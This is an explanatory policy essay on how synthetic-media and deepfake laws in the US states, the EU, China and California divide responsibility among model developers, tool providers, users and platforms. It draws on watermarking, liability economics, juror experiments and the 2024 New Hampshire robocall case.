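# Where synthetic media laws place responsibility, from model developer to distributor

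## From model to audience: who handles a synthetic video and what each can prevent

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that an AI system has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person, or something else that could pass as real. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists laws from China, South Korea, the European Union and California that require some kind of disclosure when content comes from AI. Many US states have separate laws on deepfakes in elections.

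Synthetic media laws differ most over who has to act. The company that trained the model, the company that offers it as a tool, the person who requests a fake video, and the platform that distributes it all play a part before anyone watches it. A legislature can make any of them responsible. The choice matters because each knows and can prevent different things, and because it affects which companies have a reason to build safeguards, meaning anything in a model or tool that prevents misuse or helps to trace it.

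Three bodies of law are useful to compare because they place responsibility at different points in that chain. US state election laws mostly apply to whoever makes or spreads the fake. The EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, divides duties between the company that offers a generating tool and the organisation that uses it. China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or editing media with AI, cover nearly everyone in the chain. California's AI Transparency Act and the bans on undressing tools (apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) serve as contrasts, since both apply to the maker of the tool.

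Legislators have more often placed the duty to disclose synthetic content on the users of AI tools than on the companies that provide the models. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, coded 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dating from January 2022 to January 2025. Of these, 26 required users to disclose that content was synthetic, 14 required model providers to do so, and one required both. Elections and political advertising were by far the most common subject of the user rules, with 17 documents. Only seven of the 43 became law, so the count is better evidence of what legislators proposed than of what is enforced, but five of those seven also put the duty on users.

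### One fake video, step by step

Suppose that a week before an election, a fake video circulates in which a candidate for governor withdraws from the race. Company A trained the video model, and company B offers it to the public as an app. Somebody uploaded a photograph of the candidate to the app, typed a prompt and posted the result on a social media platform.

Company A developed the model. Its engineers know what went into the training data and, from testing, how the model tends to fail, but they know nothing about this video. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split across AI supply chains generally: developers understand a model's limits but not how it is used, the users who do know that may be unaware of the limits, and nobody has all the information.

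A developer can leave material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, and build in a machine-readable mark that identifies the output as synthetic. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on fake intimate video, identifies developers and the sites that distribute models as the critical bottlenecks. That argument applies less well to election fakes. A developer can filter sexual images out of the training data, but it is hard to see what it could leave out to stop a model from showing a politician at a lectern, since generating people talking to a camera is much of what a video model is for.

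Scholars disagree about how much to ask of developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits on prohibited content are more reliable when built into the model than when every downstream company builds its own overlapping safeguards. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) counters that one model has so many uses that rules aimed at it end up broad and shallow. For the fake withdrawal, each argument seems right about a different safeguard. Company A never sees the facts that determine whether the clip is fraud or satire, but it doesn't need them to mark every output.

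Company B is the provider, the company that offers a generating system under its own name. (One company often plays both parts.) Apart from the person typing, it is the only actor with access to the request before the video exists. It has the prompt, the photograph, the account and the output, and so it has the longest list of safeguards:

- a refusal, where the tool declines the request;
- a likeness block, a filter that stops the tool from depicting real people, or certain real people;
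- a mark in the file, and a label, which is a sign that viewers can see or hear;
- a log of who asked for what, and when.

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) place extensive duties on providers, who must verify users' real identities, review their inputs and the resulting outputs, keep logs, and warn or suspend offenders. But a provider can't monitor a video once the user downloads it, and a block that recognises a sitting governor may well miss a school board candidate. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that tracing a fake to its maker also depends on the cooperation of the provider, which may be in another country.

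The person who wrote the prompt knows everything relevant to fault, including that the clip is false, who is meant to believe it, and why it has to appear this week. This person can choose not to make the clip or can label it honestly, but no technical safeguard forces them to do either, and someone who means to deceive voters will crop out a label. If they run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, company B is not involved and none of its safeguards apply.

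The platform has the file, the uploader's account, the view count and any complaints, but not the prompt. It can read a mark if the file still has one, add a label, show the clip to fewer people or remove it. It can also run a detector, a classifier that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it. Fábrega and colleagues note that such classifiers are prone to false alarms and easy to evade. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its image watermark, adds that even a reliable detector would not establish where a file came from. Removal is the strongest step available after publication, but it does not affect copies on other services.

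Viewers have only the clip and any label the platform shows. They can report the clip or try a checking tool. The candidate in the video knows it is false but controls no step in its production or distribution.

The three legal systems name these roles differently, and "provider" is the word most likely to mislead.

| Role in the example | EU AI Act | China | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
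| Trains the model for another company's tool | Model provider, outside the transparency article | Technical supporter | Covered provider, if it produced the system |
| Offers the tool | Provider | Deep synthesis service provider | Covered provider, or third-party licensee if it runs another company's system |
| Uses the tool | Deployer, unless the use is purely personal | Deep synthesis service user | No defined role |
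| Carries the video | No role if it only transmits | Service provider offering a content transmission platform | Large online platform, above 2 million monthly users |
| Offers models or apps for download | No separate role in the transparency article | Application distribution platform (apps) | GenAI hosting platform (models and code) |

The EU column follows the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under them, a campaign that made the withdrawal video would be a deployer, but a private person who made it for personal reasons and posted it on social media would not.

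### How a mark works, and who has to read it

An imperceptible watermark is a pattern that software embeds in the picture or sound itself. An encoder makes slight changes that people do not notice, and a matching decoder can later check for the pattern, even in an altered copy. The pattern may contain details about the file's origin or just an identification number that points to a record elsewhere. Whoever controls the decoder decides who can check for the watermark. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as a company's own staff can read, from controlled ones, which selected outsiders such as journalists or platforms can read, and public ones, which anyone can read. If the decoder is public, an attacker can keep altering a file and testing it until the decoder no longer detects the watermark.

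Signed metadata is stored in the file alongside the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The standard uses a manifest, a set of statements about where a file came from, how it has been edited and whether AI was involved. The generating software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, adds it to the manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A checker then confirms that the signature belongs to someone on a list of trusted signers, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since signing, but not that the statements are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust in those statements on the signer's identity.

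Metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI puts both in its generated images, reasoning that metadata can hold more information and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If someone strips the manifest from a file, a watermark can also lead a checker to a stored copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that match a file against a database of known files). Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin, and all 20 depended on a signed manifest whose hash matched.

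Even a perfect mark helps viewers only if someone downstream checks for it. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip C2PA manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing manifest doesn't show whether a video is synthetic. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing metadata, a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which works only if genuine content also has metadata and most hosts preserve it. In an election, that rule would cast doubt on genuine clips that volunteers filmed on phones too old to attach metadata.

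Public checking tools exist, but they are hard for a voter to use. OpenAI's checks images, audio files and PDFs, but only for signals associated with OpenAI's own tools. The EBU, the association of European public-service broadcasters, notes that it cannot yet check video. Google lets anyone upload an image or video to its Gemini assistant and ask whether AI made it. A voter who doubts the withdrawal clip would have to guess which company's tool produced it and then find that company's checker, which might not accept video. A platform could run the check once, on upload, and show everyone the result. China requires platforms to look for marks in file metadata, and California will require something similar of large platforms from January 2027. The European Commission only "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks.

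A mark shows only that a particular tool made or altered a file, and many altered files aren't misleading. Young and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph and gets back a file accurately marked as involving AI. A simple checker would then report the real picture as synthetic. A politician or their opponents could do this to authentic footage.

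### Duties, liability and state of mind

A duty to act requires a company or person to do a specific thing, such as marking a file, labelling a post or removing a video on notice, and failing to do it is a breach even if nobody is harmed. Liability for harm depends on an injury and on who is responsible for it. California's law imposes a duty to act. Under SB 1000, the September 2026 amendment whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a violation carries a $5,000 penalty and each day counts separately, so a provider that left out the required mark for 30 days would owe $150,000 even if its tool had deceived nobody. The candidate cannot bring that case; only the state's Attorney General or a city or county lawyer can. A candidate who sued for the harm itself would usually have to show that the video caused it, which is difficult when the loss is an unknown number of votes.

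Penalties differ in who initiates them and how much that party must prove. A regulator can usually impose an administrative fine without a trial, and can scale it to the size of the company. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In a civil suit, the injured person or a government lawyer seeks money or an order to take the video down. A week before an election, the order matters far more than the money. A criminal case needs a prosecutor and the highest standard of proof, and it can end in prison, which is a much greater threat to the person who typed the prompt than to a company. Some laws combine these penalties. The Chinese provisions refer violations to other laws, call for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious, and allow police sanctions and prosecution.

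Many laws also require a particular state of mind. Intent means wanting the result, such as deceiving voters. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant fact, such as that the video is fake. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Each requirement limits who the law reaches, and some parties in the chain are more likely to meet it than others. The person who faked the withdrawal had intent. Company B almost certainly did not, though it might count as reckless if it had ignored a run of complaints about the same trick. Company A had never heard of the candidate. A law that requires intent to deceive will therefore rarely reach past the people who make and spread the fake, however broad its definitions are.

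The EU's labelling duty applies whether or not anyone intended to deceive, according to the law firm Covington's reading of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. On that reading, an advertising agency that forgot the label has broken the rule.

If a ban on removing marks does not require intent, a literal reading would cover people who did not know the mark was there, because ordinary image compression can destroy a watermark. Seven of the documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied forbid removal, but only an Ohio bill limited its ban to removal meant to conceal that AI made the content. China also moved toward considering intent. Its 2022 provisions bar anyone from using technical measures to delete or conceal marks and labels, while the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) forbid doing so "maliciously".

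Knowledge requirements can discourage companies from looking for violations. Under SB 1000, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has altered the licensed system so that it no longer complies, for instance by disabling the marks, must end the licence or send a formal notice within 72 hours. Under the same provision, the provider need not monitor or investigate its licensees, so one that wants to keep a paying customer has some reason not to check.

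## How legal responsibility changes what a developer spends on safeguards

A company that offers a video tool pays for its own safeguards, while most of the harm from fakes falls on other people. Unless that harm also costs the company money, the company has no financial reason to prevent it. A law can impose that cost, and sometimes a contract or the company's customers can too.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the least cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a similar test to AI systems and warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule leaves free of liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. In the case of the fake withdrawal video, the cheapest cost avoider is plainly the person who typed the prompt, who could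 simply have not made the video. But that person may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, and then the useful question is who else could have prevented the harm at the least cost.

### A $1 million filter

An imaginary company trained a video model and runs it as a public tool, so it is both developer and provider. Fakes from the tool cause $5 million of harm a year. A filter costing $1 million a year would prevent $3 million of that harm, a net gain to society of $2 million a year.

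The filter costs the company $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so the company installs it only if it has to pay for more than one third of that harm. With a 20% share, the filter would save the company only $600,000, so it doesn't install it, but with a 40% share it would save $1.2 million, so it does. A company that pays for 40% of the harm therefore makes the same decision about this filter as one that pays for all of it. Safeguards that prevent less harm per dollar require a larger share. If human reviewers would cost another $1 million and prevent another $1.2 million of harm, the company would hire them only if it had to pay for more than five sixths of the harm.

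Filters also block lawful uses. One that stops a tool from depicting politicians will stop satirists, as well as campaigns that want to dub their own candidate into Spanish. Suppose those uses are worth $2.5 million to the people who would have made and watched them, but the company loses only $500,000 in subscriptions. Including the $1 million cost of the filter itself, society would give up $3.5 million to prevent $3 million of harm. A company bearing all the harm would still install the filter, because it would save $3 million for $1.5 million. It would do the same if it bore any share above one half, but at 40% it would leave the filter out, which is better for society.

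A developer held legally responsible for fakes pays for the ones it lets through but pays very little for the satire it blocks. This seems to strengthen the case for heavy responsibility where a safeguard barely affects honest users, as with an invisible watermark, and to weaken it where the safeguard blocks real people's likenesses.

### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call someone judgment-proof if they can't pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

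Suppose the video company is responsible for all the harm but has only $1 million to lose. Without the filter it owes $5 million, and with the filter it owes $2 million. It loses its $1 million either way, so the filter saves it nothing. The filter becomes worthwhile only if the company has more than $3 million, so that it has something left after paying for the filter and the remaining damages. Shavell's own model is less abrupt because care reduces the chance of an accident of fixed size. Injurers with very few assets take no care, and the others take more care the more they own.

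The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, which the example has assumed so far, the company pays whenever its tool causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court treated the filter as reasonable care, a company that had installed it would owe nothing, so the filter would be worth buying for any company with more than $1 million to lose. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes their liability. But victims then bear the remaining $2 million. The court also has to judge what the filter costs, what it prevents and what it wrongly blocks. If it overlooks the satirists, it will require a filter that does more harm than good.

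The companies that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. A law could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out people with few assets, which in this field would include many small developers. Compulsory insurance tends to help when the insurer can see how careful its customer is, and to make customers less careful when it can't. An insurer could easily confirm that a company has a filter, but checking that the filter still works after every model update would be much harder.

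### Gatekeepers and the ways around them

People who make fakes also often escape liability because nobody can find them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from the inability to pay, which earlier writers had treated as the same thing. The distinction matters because a higher penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught but does nothing to deter someone with no money. For someone who can pay, a one-in-ten chance of owing $500,000 deters about as much as a certain bill of $50,000.

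When direct penalties fail for either reason, the law can instead penalise someone whose help the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for rules that penalise private parties who could have stopped misconduct by refusing to cooperate. The wider question of when to penalise people for not preventing someone else's misconduct also comes up for accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Providers and platforms both fit Kraakman's description well, since a provider can refuse a prompt and a platform can refuse to carry the video.

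A gatekeeper is useful only if wrongdoers can't easily go elsewhere. Suppose the $1 million filter blocks $3 million of harm, but two thirds of that harm moves to an open-weight model. The filter then prevents only $1 million of harm, which equals its cost, so society gains nothing. The company still saves $3 million in liability, because a court would hold it responsible only for fakes from its own tool. The effect of gatekeeper liability therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and how much skill they take to use. A developer that releases an open-weight model is a gatekeeper only until the release, because people can then use the model without its cooperation.

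### Why fines for missing marks produce marks

A fine changes a company's spending only on the things that determine the fine. At the $5,000 a day set by California's SB 1000, a company that left its videos unmarked for a year would owe $1.825 million. If marking cost the imaginary company $100,000 a year, it would start marking. The $1 million filter would not reduce the fine, because the videos it let through would still need marks. Even if the fine counted each unmarked video separately, a filter that refused one request in a thousand would cut the fine by only a thousandth, while marking would eliminate it. Once the company marks everything, it owes nothing under this rule, even for a fake that does enormous damage.

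Liability for harm has nearly the opposite effect. It gives the company a reason to refuse harmful requests, and possibly a reason to avoid marks, since victims can use a mark to identify whose tool made the fake. If victims could trace only a quarter of the harm to the company, it would pay for only that quarter, even if it were legally responsible for all of it. That is less than the third needed to make the filter worthwhile. A duty to mark can therefore make liability for harm more effective, if the marks survive long enough for victims to find them.

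### When two companies share the work

If one company trains a model and another sells a tool built on it, each may hope the other will pay for safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes the relationship as a game with three steps. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The upstream company then develops the technology to a certain level, and the downstream company improves it further and brings it to market. In the paper's example, the upstream company gets 80% of the revenue and raises performance to 21, and the downstream company raises it to 25. They divide the resulting revenue of 25 into 20 and 5. Across many such markets, some downstream companies improve the technology, some sell it as it is, and some stay out.

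That paper was about performance. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator that can set a minimum level for either company or both. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and the companies earn:

- upstream: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- downstream: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the level of safety that the upstream company hands over and β₁ is the final level. δ is the upstream company's share of the revenue, and *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety. *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two companies' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

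Suppose *r* and both costs are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the upstream company takes safety to 0.25, the downstream company raises it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. If a regulator requires the downstream company to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two already achieve, the upstream company spends nothing. It knows that its partner must meet the minimum regardless and can do so alone at a tiny profit. The upstream company's earnings rise to 0.245, the downstream company's fall to about 0.005, and final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to 25%. Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this simple type where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak minimum on the downstream company will backfire in this way.

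Setting minimums for both companies works much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the upstream company and 1 for the downstream company, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies could not achieve this through a private promise, because the downstream company moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

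Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfiring in a newer model with one upstream provider of a language model and several competing downstream companies. A minimum below the level that the downstream companies would reach anyway changes nothing, and a higher one increases total spending on safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the upstream company invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it gets a lower price if it skimps on safety. In the earlier model, the companies divide the revenue before they invest.

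Even so, Tsoy finds that the upstream company may spend too little on safety. A safer model benefits every downstream company, and together they would pay for one, but each negotiates its fee alone. Audits of the upstream model can make it safer, though very strict audits may drive the upstream company out of the market. Fines for accidents also raise total safety spending. These results assume perfect enforcement and apply to fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce.

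Neither model fits deepfakes closely. Both assume that an unsafe product costs the companies money, as it would if a travel agency's chatbot gave customers bad legal advice (Tsoy's example). But a person who orders a fake video of a candidate gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on someone else. If safety brings in no revenue, the formulas above give an unregulated safety level of zero, which a weak minimum can't reduce. So backfiring is a worry mainly where companies already spend voluntarily. Free-riding remains a problem, because a duty on the app alone gives the company that trained the model no direct reason to build safeguards. That may not matter for a mark that the app can add itself, but it matters a good deal for a safeguard that only the developer can build.

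### How jurors divide the blame

In an American negligence case, a jury often decides the share that the worked example called *s*. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people decide this share when generative AI is involved. The study recruited 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, registered its main predictions in advance, and gave each person two of four invented cases.

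Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that developed and ran it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them.

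Of the 190 people whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. When they had to reassign that fault, the company often did not receive all of it. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. That count overstates the shift because it includes people who simply scaled up everyone's percentage. After allowing for scaling, fault still shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers.

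Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript each initially assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, one raised the company's share to 55%, another raised it to 47%, and the third cut it to 30%. If juries treated the imaginary video company the same way, the $1 million filter would be worth installing at the first two shares but not at the third.

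Victims fared worse in the hypothetical case closest to a deepfake. A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted recordings in which she begged for help, and a stranger used one to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her. He paid $100,000. The fan had made one recording with an AI tool and the others with older software, and the police could not tell which one the scammer had played. In the larger of the two groups that judged this case, 44 of 52 answers gave the AI company no fault. The case was written so that the company did not cause the harm, so the result mostly shows that people followed the facts. Still, many real lawsuits over fakes will also involve a culprit nobody can find and a tool that may or may not have made the file.

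US states also differ on what happens when one of the parties at fault can't pay. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, less the victim's own share of the fault. With several liability, a company that juries usually find 10% at fault would save $300,000 by installing the filter. It would save the full $3 million under joint and several liability if the users who made the fakes had no money and the victims were blameless. A company found 0% at fault would save nothing under either rule.

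Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. One objection is that jurors who knew the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, but the experiment found little sign of this. After participants learned about a rule with a fault threshold, 10 of their 258 answers moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned of one. However, participants worked alone, while real jurors deliberate. The researchers also accept that the rule could be costly for small developers.

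### Contracts and reputation

Companies can rearrange legal responsibility between themselves. Suppose the law makes an app pay for all $5 million of harm, but only the model's developer can build the filter. The app would pay up to $3 million for the filter, and the developer can build it for $1 million, so both would gain from a deal at a price between those amounts. Nguyen and colleagues left the division between developer and deployer out of their experiment, reasoning that corporations can settle it by contract.

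The deal depends on the app having enough money to lose. An app with $1 million in assets has no more reason to buy the filter than the judgment-proof company had to build it. The app also has to know what it is buying, and Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality stops companies from sharing what they know about risks. If the model is open-weight and free to download, there may be no payment to negotiate over. A contract also divides losses only between the companies that sign it and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, allocates nothing to the person harmed.

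The threat of bad publicity can also lead developers to spend on safeguards, without a court. In Tsoy's model, bad publicity and regulatory penalties enter the downstream company's costs in the same way, and both give the upstream company a reason to invest, because its customers will pay more for a model that is less likely to embarrass them. But the public has to know which tool made a fake, and the company's customers have to care. A company that also sells office software has a lot to lose from a scandal, while a site whose customers come to it for fake nudes may gain business from the publicity. If such a site also has few assets, damages won't deter it either, which leaves non-financial penalties such as shutting down the tool or imprisoning the people who run it.

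## US state election laws: responsibility on those who make and spread the fake

Most US election deepfake laws put responsibility on the people who make or spread the fake, and some expressly exempt the company whose tool produced it. California and Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019, and most other states that have one acted in 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to policy scholar Stefani Langehennig's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reports that NCSL counted 29 in effect by August, because courts had permanently barred California and Hawaii from enforcing theirs. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and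 Cleland, 2026) still put the number of states that had enacted a law at 31 on midterm election day, 3 November 2026.

In 28 of the 31 states, the law requires disclosure, so a campaign can keep running a fake if it is labeled. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon as a fourth. Labels may also do less than legislators hope. Langehennig, in the Kansas Press Association article, describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI images. But labels that only identified an image as AI-generated barely changed how willing people were to share it.

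### Who commits the offence

The offence in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* applies only to someone who both creates a deepfake video and causes its publication, so a supporter who reposts somebody else's video doesn't commit it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* applies to anyone who disseminates a deepfake or contracts to do so, whoever made it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* (2026) covers creating, using and disseminating fakes.

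The other four are disclosure laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) covers anyone who distributes an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate to voters. The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) covers those who pay for or sponsor one while "working in an official election capacity", which seems to exclude private citizens. The Arizona Legislature's *Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* covers anyone who both creates and distributes one. Alabama's statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, covers anyone who distributes one or agrees to.

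| State | State of mind | When it applies | Is a labelled fake lawful? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | From 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | No | Up to 90 days in jail, $1,000 or both; up to 5 years for a repeat offence |
| Texas | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Within 30 days of an election | No | Up to a year in jail, a $4,000 fine or both |
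| Maryland | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent such as influencing a vote | All year | No | Up to 5 years in prison, $5,000 or both |
| Colorado | Knowledge or recklessness | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Yes | At least $100, or at least 10% of the money spent on promotion |
| Montana | Knew or should have known, plus intent to injure or deceive | Within 60 days of the start of voting | Yes | Civil penalty, rising to a felony on the third finding |
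| Arizona | Knowledge, plus intent to injure and mislead | 90 days before an election | Yes | Civil penalty for each day |
| Alabama | Knowledge, plus intent to harm a candidate and change votes by deception | 90 days before an election | Yes | Misdemeanour; felony for a repeat within five years |

Colorado is the only one of the seven states that doesn't require proof of purpose. In the other six, the law would clearly cover the person who faked the governor candidate's withdrawal, but not a voter who believed the clip and passed it on. Maryland also requires that the deepfake cause, or be meant to cause, harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The act doesn't define that harm, and Langehennig points out that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically count as harm.

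The time windows suit fakes like the withdrawal clip, which does its damage in the last week, but campaigns still argue over them. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint in September 2026 over ads by the incumbent, Dan Patrick. The ads showed Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin argues that the 30-day window should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign took the ads down and called the video "obvious parody".

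Windows that close on election day miss fake evidence of fraud that appears after the vote. Powers Gardner and Cleland report that election officials now worry more about this kind of fake than about fake candidate ads. Los Angeles County's registrar found that people had used AI on public footage of ballot counting in the June 2026 primary to support fraud claims. All seven statutes require a false depiction of a person or, in Montana, of a political party, so they may not cover footage of a counting room that shows nobody in particular. Maryland comes closest to dealing with the problem, by requiring its chief election administrator to publish corrections after credible reports of false voting information.

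### Penalties, and who is left to sue

Candidates face the heaviest penalties. A Minnesota court must strip a convicted candidate for state or local office of the nomination or the office. That should worry a campaign manager much more than a $1,000 fine would, but it does not deter someone who posts anonymously.

Colorado's 10% minimum penalty at least rises with the amount spent on an ad. By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in the election cycle, with nearly $80 million spent on them. At that average of just under $490,000 per ad, Colorado's minimum would be about $49,000. About 7 in 10 of the ads did not disclose AI use, but many of those probably broke no law, because the count includes harmless uses and ads in states without a rule.

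Minnesota lets the person depicted, an injured candidate or a prosecutor ask a court for an order against a fake video, even before it is released. Colorado courts must hear such requests "at the earliest practical time". In Maryland, only the state can enforce the deepfake ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

A court order must bind someone, though, and the exemptions remove most of the parties a candidate could find. Federal law requires broadcasters to air ads from legally qualified candidates, and Minnesota exempts only stations airing ads under that requirement. Colorado, Montana, Alabama and Maryland exempt news coverage that notes doubts about the material's authenticity. Colorado and Montana also exempt stations paid to run the ad, while Maryland exempts them only if they made a good-faith effort to check it.

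Colorado, Arizona, Montana and Maryland also exempt online services that carry other people's posts, in line with Section 230, the federal statute that shields such services from most liability for user content. Alabama exempts them unless they know the material is prohibited and intend harm. Minnesota has no such exemption, and X Corp., which runs X, has sued over its law. If an anonymous account posted the withdrawal clip in Colorado, the candidate would have a right to a quick court order but no defendant they could reach.

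Colorado, Arizona, Montana and Maryland exempt satire. Alabama protects parody only when it relies on a human impersonator and not on technology, so parody made with a video model is not protected. Minnesota and Texas list no exemption for satire, but Minnesota's definition covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and Texas's law applies only if the maker meant to deceive.

### The maker of the tool

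Colorado exempts "the provider of technology used in the creation of a deepfake". Arizona reaches the same result by excluding the provider of any technology used to make synthetic media from its definition of "creator". Alabama's definition also excludes developers and providers, but the wording is clumsier because the exclusion applies "solely for the distribution" of someone else's political material, which model developers do not normally do. This makes little difference, since the Alabama offence is distribution.

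Minnesota, Texas, Maryland and Montana have no exemption for toolmakers and have little need for one, because a company that offers a video app doesn't disseminate its users' clips, cause their publication or sponsor them. Toolmakers are slightly more likely to be liable in Maryland, where the law uses the verb "create", since a court might say that the company whose system generated the video created it. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended to influence a vote.

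This outcome partly reflects lobbying. Miller (2025) reported for the legal news service MLex that in February 2025 technology companies were pressing for changes to bills in Connecticut and Maryland because they feared liability for tools and platforms. The *Tracker* of state bills kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen shows that the Connecticut bills failed in 2025 and 2026. Maryland's 2025 bills also failed, and the act the state passed in 2026 protects online services.

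Colorado requires the campaign to disclose which tool it used. A label is valid only if the file's metadata includes the disclosure statement, the identity of the tool, and the date and time of creation, in a form that later users can't easily remove. If the campaign's video app doesn't write this metadata, the campaign must add it. The app's provider is exempt whether or not the app writes the metadata.

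### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer admitted in February that he was behind the call (Johnson, 2024).

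New Hampshire had no election deepfake law at the time, so prosecutors charged Kramer under older statutes against suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate. Kramer said the calls were meant to warn people about AI. The defence also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, had already fined Kramer $6 million, but for the false caller ID rather than the cloned voice.

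Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the network, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC because it had a specific duty to verify callers and had vouched for the caller ID without checking it properly. A provider that left out a required mark would be liable in a similar way. ElevenLabs had no comparable duty, and no regulator fined it, but it suspended the account that made the recording.

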